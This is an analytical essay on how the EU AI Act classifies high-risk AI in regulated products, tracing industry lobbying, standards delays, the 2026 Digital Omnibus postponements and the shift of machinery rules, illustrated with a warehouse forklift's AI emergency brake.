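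Annex II had two sections. Section A listed laws built on the New Legislative Framework (NLF), such as those on machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. High-risk AI in these products would have to meet the AI Act's requirements directly. Section B listed laws on vehicles, aircraft, trains and ships. For AI in these products, the requirements would take effect only through the sector's own rules. The adopted Act has the same two sections in its Annex I.

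The second condition depends on each sector's rules about which products need an outside check. It is difficult to apply because some product laws require that check only from manufacturers that have not followed harmonised standards. BusinessEurope's *Simplifying the EU Digital Rulebook* (2025) argues that if a manufacturer follows the standards, its AI should not be classed as high-risk. But according to the paper, the Commission treats AI under the Radio Equipment Directive as high-risk whether or not standards exist.

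BusinessEurope's reading is closer to the everyday meaning of "required". But it would let a company take its AI out of the high-risk class by following product standards that might not mention training data or human oversight.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI of July 2026 mostly supports the Commission. It provides that a high-risk classification does not affect the manufacturer's choice of assessment procedure, including one based on standards, which implies that a product can be high-risk even if its manufacturer assesses it alone. BusinessEurope did gain something on radio equipment, because a product that needs an outside assessment solely for risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, no longer meets the second condition for high-risk classification.

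### The "clear regulatory gap"

In 2021, BusinessEurope demanded that a gap be demonstrated and asked for the classification rules to be consistent with the laws in Annex II. Its key messages included no example of a conflict between the rules and those laws. Ibec believed product law was already "effectively addressing" the risks of certain industrial AI, and named two problems.

One concern was duplication in medical devices. A company that sells diagnostic software must already manage its risks and write technical documentation under medical device law, and the AI Act also requires both. The other concern was that the proposal changed established concepts from the New Legislative Framework (NLF), such as "putting into service". Under the machinery law of the time, this meant the first use of a machine, while under the proposal it meant supplying an AI system for first use. If a factory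 received a machine in March and switched it on in June, the date of putting into service could be March under the proposal and June under the machinery law.

Ibec proposed fairly modest remedies. It wanted all sectors to be allowed to include the new risk management duties in their existing processes, as the proposal allowed banks to do. It also wanted to spare product manufacturers the duties that only the AI's supplier could fulfil. The adopted Act lets companies combine the risk and quality management required by different laws.

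Medical device law already requires devices to be safe, so there is no regulatory gap at that general level. But it has no detailed equivalent of the AI Act's rules on whether training data represent the patients on whom a device will be used. The European Union maintains in the 2026 law that the Act covers risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and so complements product law "without duplicating" it. This claim is more convincing for the substance of the rules than for the paperwork.

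The 2026 law nevertheless contains a version of BusinessEurope's test. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where companies can be excused from particular AI Act duties because a Section A law offers equal or better protection. It must compare the laws duty by duty, and each AI Act duty still applies unless the Commission finds an equivalent. BusinessEurope had wanted no new duties until someone had demonstrated a gap in existing law.

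In November 2023, BusinessEurope complained about "bolting" AI to product safety law and named general-purpose AI as one of the main problems. Product safety law relies on manufacturers knowing what their products are for, which is difficult when the same model can write code and screen job applicants.

BusinessEurope also thought the draft had too many notions of risk. Article 3 contained "risk" and "serious risk", and Articles 65 and 67 used the terms again. Negotiators had added "significant risk" and were proposing "systemic risk". BusinessEurope asked the negotiators to align these terms with the Market Surveillance Regulation, the EU law on checking products already on sale.

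BusinessEurope's complaint was probably about how lawmakers had adapted the New Legislative Framework (NLF), not about the framework itself. In its July 2025 paper, BusinessEurope urged the EU to uphold "the NLF approach" in cybersecurity law because it lets companies assess low-risk products themselves.

### Who checks a high-risk system

Article 43 of the proposal provided different routes to the CE mark:

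- **Most Annex III uses:** The provider uses internal control. It checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the requirements and signs a declaration of conformity.
- **Remote biometric identification:** The provider can choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or "common specifications", which are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself. Otherwise it needs a notified body.
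- **Products under Section A:** The manufacturer follows the product's usual procedure, which now also covers the AI requirements. If the product law lets manufacturers that follow standards skip the outside assessment, they can do so only if they have also applied standards for all the AI requirements.

Standards matter even when providers assess their own systems. Article 15 of the proposal required an "appropriate level" of accuracy, and Ibec wanted to know what that meant. A harmonised standard could specify how to measure accuracy for a given type of system. A provider that followed it would benefit from the presumption of conformity and would not have to defend its own method.

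BusinessEurope welcomed internal control and harmonised standards, and asked for alignment with international standards and with certificates issued under EU cybersecurity schemes. Article 42 of the proposal partly met the request on certificates, because it presumed that a certified system met the cybersecurity requirements that its certificate covered. The 2026 law adds a similar rule for products that comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products.

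Aligning European standards with international ones would spare exporters from testing the same system twice. But international committees have no reason to write their standards around EU fundamental rights law, so European standards bodies would often have to add to those standards.

### Objections to private standards and self-assessment

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised this system in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They argued that private standards bodies would settle questions about fundamental rights, and that few AI systems would undergo an outside check.

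Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 8 per cent of qualified men and 11 per cent of qualified women. Engineers can agree on how to measure the difference, but a technical committee has no democratic mandate to decide whether it is acceptable, which is a question about discrimination.

Defenders of the system can reply that the requirements are set in law and that providers can meet them without following the standards. The Commission also decides whether to publish a standard's reference, and complying with the standard gives no presumption of conformity unless it does. Ibec argued that European and international standards are written by specialists and respond to market demand. It wanted common specifications to be used only in exceptional cases, with stakeholders involved in writing them.

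These replies are more convincing for measurement methods than for rights. Most companies will follow a published standard even if it is voluntary, because proving compliance another way is riskier. Common specifications would at least come from a public institution, but Ibec wanted fewer of them.

The critics described the proposal's rules on outside checks accurately. Biometrics was the only area of Annex III in which a provider might need a notified body, and this is still true under the European Union's 2026 law. In its defence, the Commission argued that few people yet knew how to audit AI, and Ibec likewise described expertise in auditing stand-alone systems as "evolving". That was a reasonable argument in 2021, but it justifies delaying outside checks rather than exempting providers permanently. The Commission can extend these checks to other Annex III uses by delegated act.

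### Late standards and the new deadlines

In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to develop the AI standards by 30 April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In March 2026 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a research briefing for the European Parliament, still listed the absence of harmonised standards as a bottleneck, along with delays in designating national authorities and assessment bodies. In July the European Union gave the "delayed availability of standards" as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The law sets no new deadline for the standards, and it is uncertain how many will be ready before the rules apply.

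The delay in standards weakens the system BusinessEurope had welcomed. Without standards, providers of recruitment software can still assess themselves, but they have to work out alone what the law requires. Providers of remote biometric identification lose the option of self-assessment, as do manufacturers covered by product laws that allow it only when standards are applied. The delay therefore means more outside checks, while few bodies exist to carry them out.

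In July 2025, BusinessEurope asked for at least 24 more months for both Annex I and Annex III. It pointed out that the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems were due only six months before the rules for Annex III systems were to apply in August 2026. Energy companies would have even less time, because member states had until July 2026 to identify critical entities.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other compliance tools. The rules would apply to Annex III systems six months after the Commission confirmed that these were available, and to AI in products after 12 months. They would apply by fixed final dates even without that confirmation.

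BusinessEurope's *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025), a press release issued the same day, praised the "flexibility given to the AI Act implementation" and called for the measures to be strengthened. It also denied that the Commission was "yielding to external pressure". BusinessEurope's *The Digital Rulebook at a turning point* (2026) reports that the organisation's director general repeated its readiness to support the omnibus at a meeting with Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen.

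Niestadt reports that other business groups disagreed about the flexible start. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the dates linked to standards and guidance. The technology association CCIA Europe preferred fixed dates. Telecoms associations wanted a full year after the standards were in place. Campaign groups and many members of the public questioned the need for any delay.

Parliament and the Council chose the fixed dates. Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules for Annex III systems would have started to apply.

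| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

BusinessEurope thus got a shorter postponement than it had asked for. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, although the rules will now apply even if the standards are still missing.

The delay may also exempt some systems permanently. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Each month of postponement therefore increases the number of systems that qualify for this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

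### Safety components and machinery

The 2026 law also changes the first condition of Article 6(1) by narrowing the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, user assistance, performance or quality control does not count as a safety component. However, AI still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose.

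In a lift, for example, AI that detects whether the doorway is clear is a safety component, but AI that predicts where passengers will be waiting is not if a wrong prediction only makes them wait longer. Because of the exception for dangerous failures, the new definition is only slightly narrower than the old one.

The rules for machinery changed more, because lawmakers moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of Annex I. Most of the AI Act therefore no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are AI standards under that regulation, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show that they meet the new requirements.

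VDMA, the German machinery association, insisted on this move during the negotiations and said it would rather keep the original provisions than accept a "halfway solution". *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, claims that the change saves a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in duplicated first-year costs. This is many times the Commission's 2021 estimate for a single system, though the two figures are not directly comparable. DIGITALEUROPE's members stand to gain from the change, but the Commission has since acknowledged that several of its own estimates may have been too low.

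Medical devices remained in Section A, so the overlap that Ibec complained about in 2021 still exists. DIGITALEUROPE called this a missed opportunity. By contrast, the Standing Committee of European Doctors warned that changes to medical device law could make the AI Act's safeguards inapplicable, according to Niestadt.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objected to the machinery move. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), ETUC representatives Ståhl and Romani argue that the Act could already prevent duplication, and that nobody yet knows how fully its safeguards will carry over. They accept that the AI Act's standards will provide some continuity, but point out that standards cannot create protections missing from the law.

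They also describe the period until August 2028 as a "lay-by" in which workers' safeguards are stranded. This overstates the effect of the move, because the high-risk rules did not yet apply to machinery and, with the postponement, would have started on 2 August 2028 even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The move creates a different risk, that the Commission might adopt its delegated act late or leave something out.

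### The forklift's emergency brake

To illustrate their concern, Ståhl and Romani describe a warehouse forklift whose AI detects imminent collisions and applies the emergency brake. A worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the AI fails to recognise the person, and the driver has to brake instead. Nothing records whether the sensors, the training data or the AI itself was at fault.

The AI is a safety component under all three versions of the law because its purpose is to prevent injuries and its failure endangers people. A manufacturer could not avoid this classification by calling the system "driver assistance", because the 2026 exclusion does not cover AI whose failure would be dangerous.

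The second condition is less certain because it depends on machinery law. On the same day as the AI Act proposal, the Commission proposed a new machinery law that would have required an outside assessment for machines with AI that performs safety functions. If both proposals had become law unchanged, the brake would have been high-risk.

But the Machinery Regulation adopted in 2023 requires the assessment only where such a system uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A forklift brake that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly meets that description, but it may not if the manufacturer froze the model before sale. In that case, the manufacturer could probably assess the forklift without a third party, and the AI would not be high-risk under either the 2024 Act or the 2026 amendments, even though its failure could kill someone.

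| | 2021 proposal | 2024 Act | 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety component? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside assessment required? | Yes, under the machinery proposal | Yes if "self-evolving"; otherwise doubtful | Same as the 2024 Act |
| If both conditions are met | AI Act requirements apply directly | AI Act requirements apply directly, originally from 2 August 2027 | Machinery law must contain equivalent requirements by 2 August 2028 |

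If the brake is high-risk, the AI Act's requirements address much of what went wrong in the example. The manufacturer would have to test the system on suitable data, which should include partly hidden people, and build in logging to help investigators trace a failure. Human oversight is more complicated. Ibec argued in 2021 that built-in safety measures can protect factory workers better than human supervision, and an emergency brake is useful because it can react before the driver does. The driver would still need to know when the system is faulty and how to switch it off.

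Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission must carry these requirements over into machinery law, together with the manufacturer's duties to manage quality, keep logs, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents. The list does not include Article 26, which contains the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI, including an employer's duty to inform workers and their representatives before introducing such a system at work. Article 26 no longer applies to AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a machine, so the warehouse's owner would not have this duty under the AI Act, even if the Commission transfers everything on its list on time.
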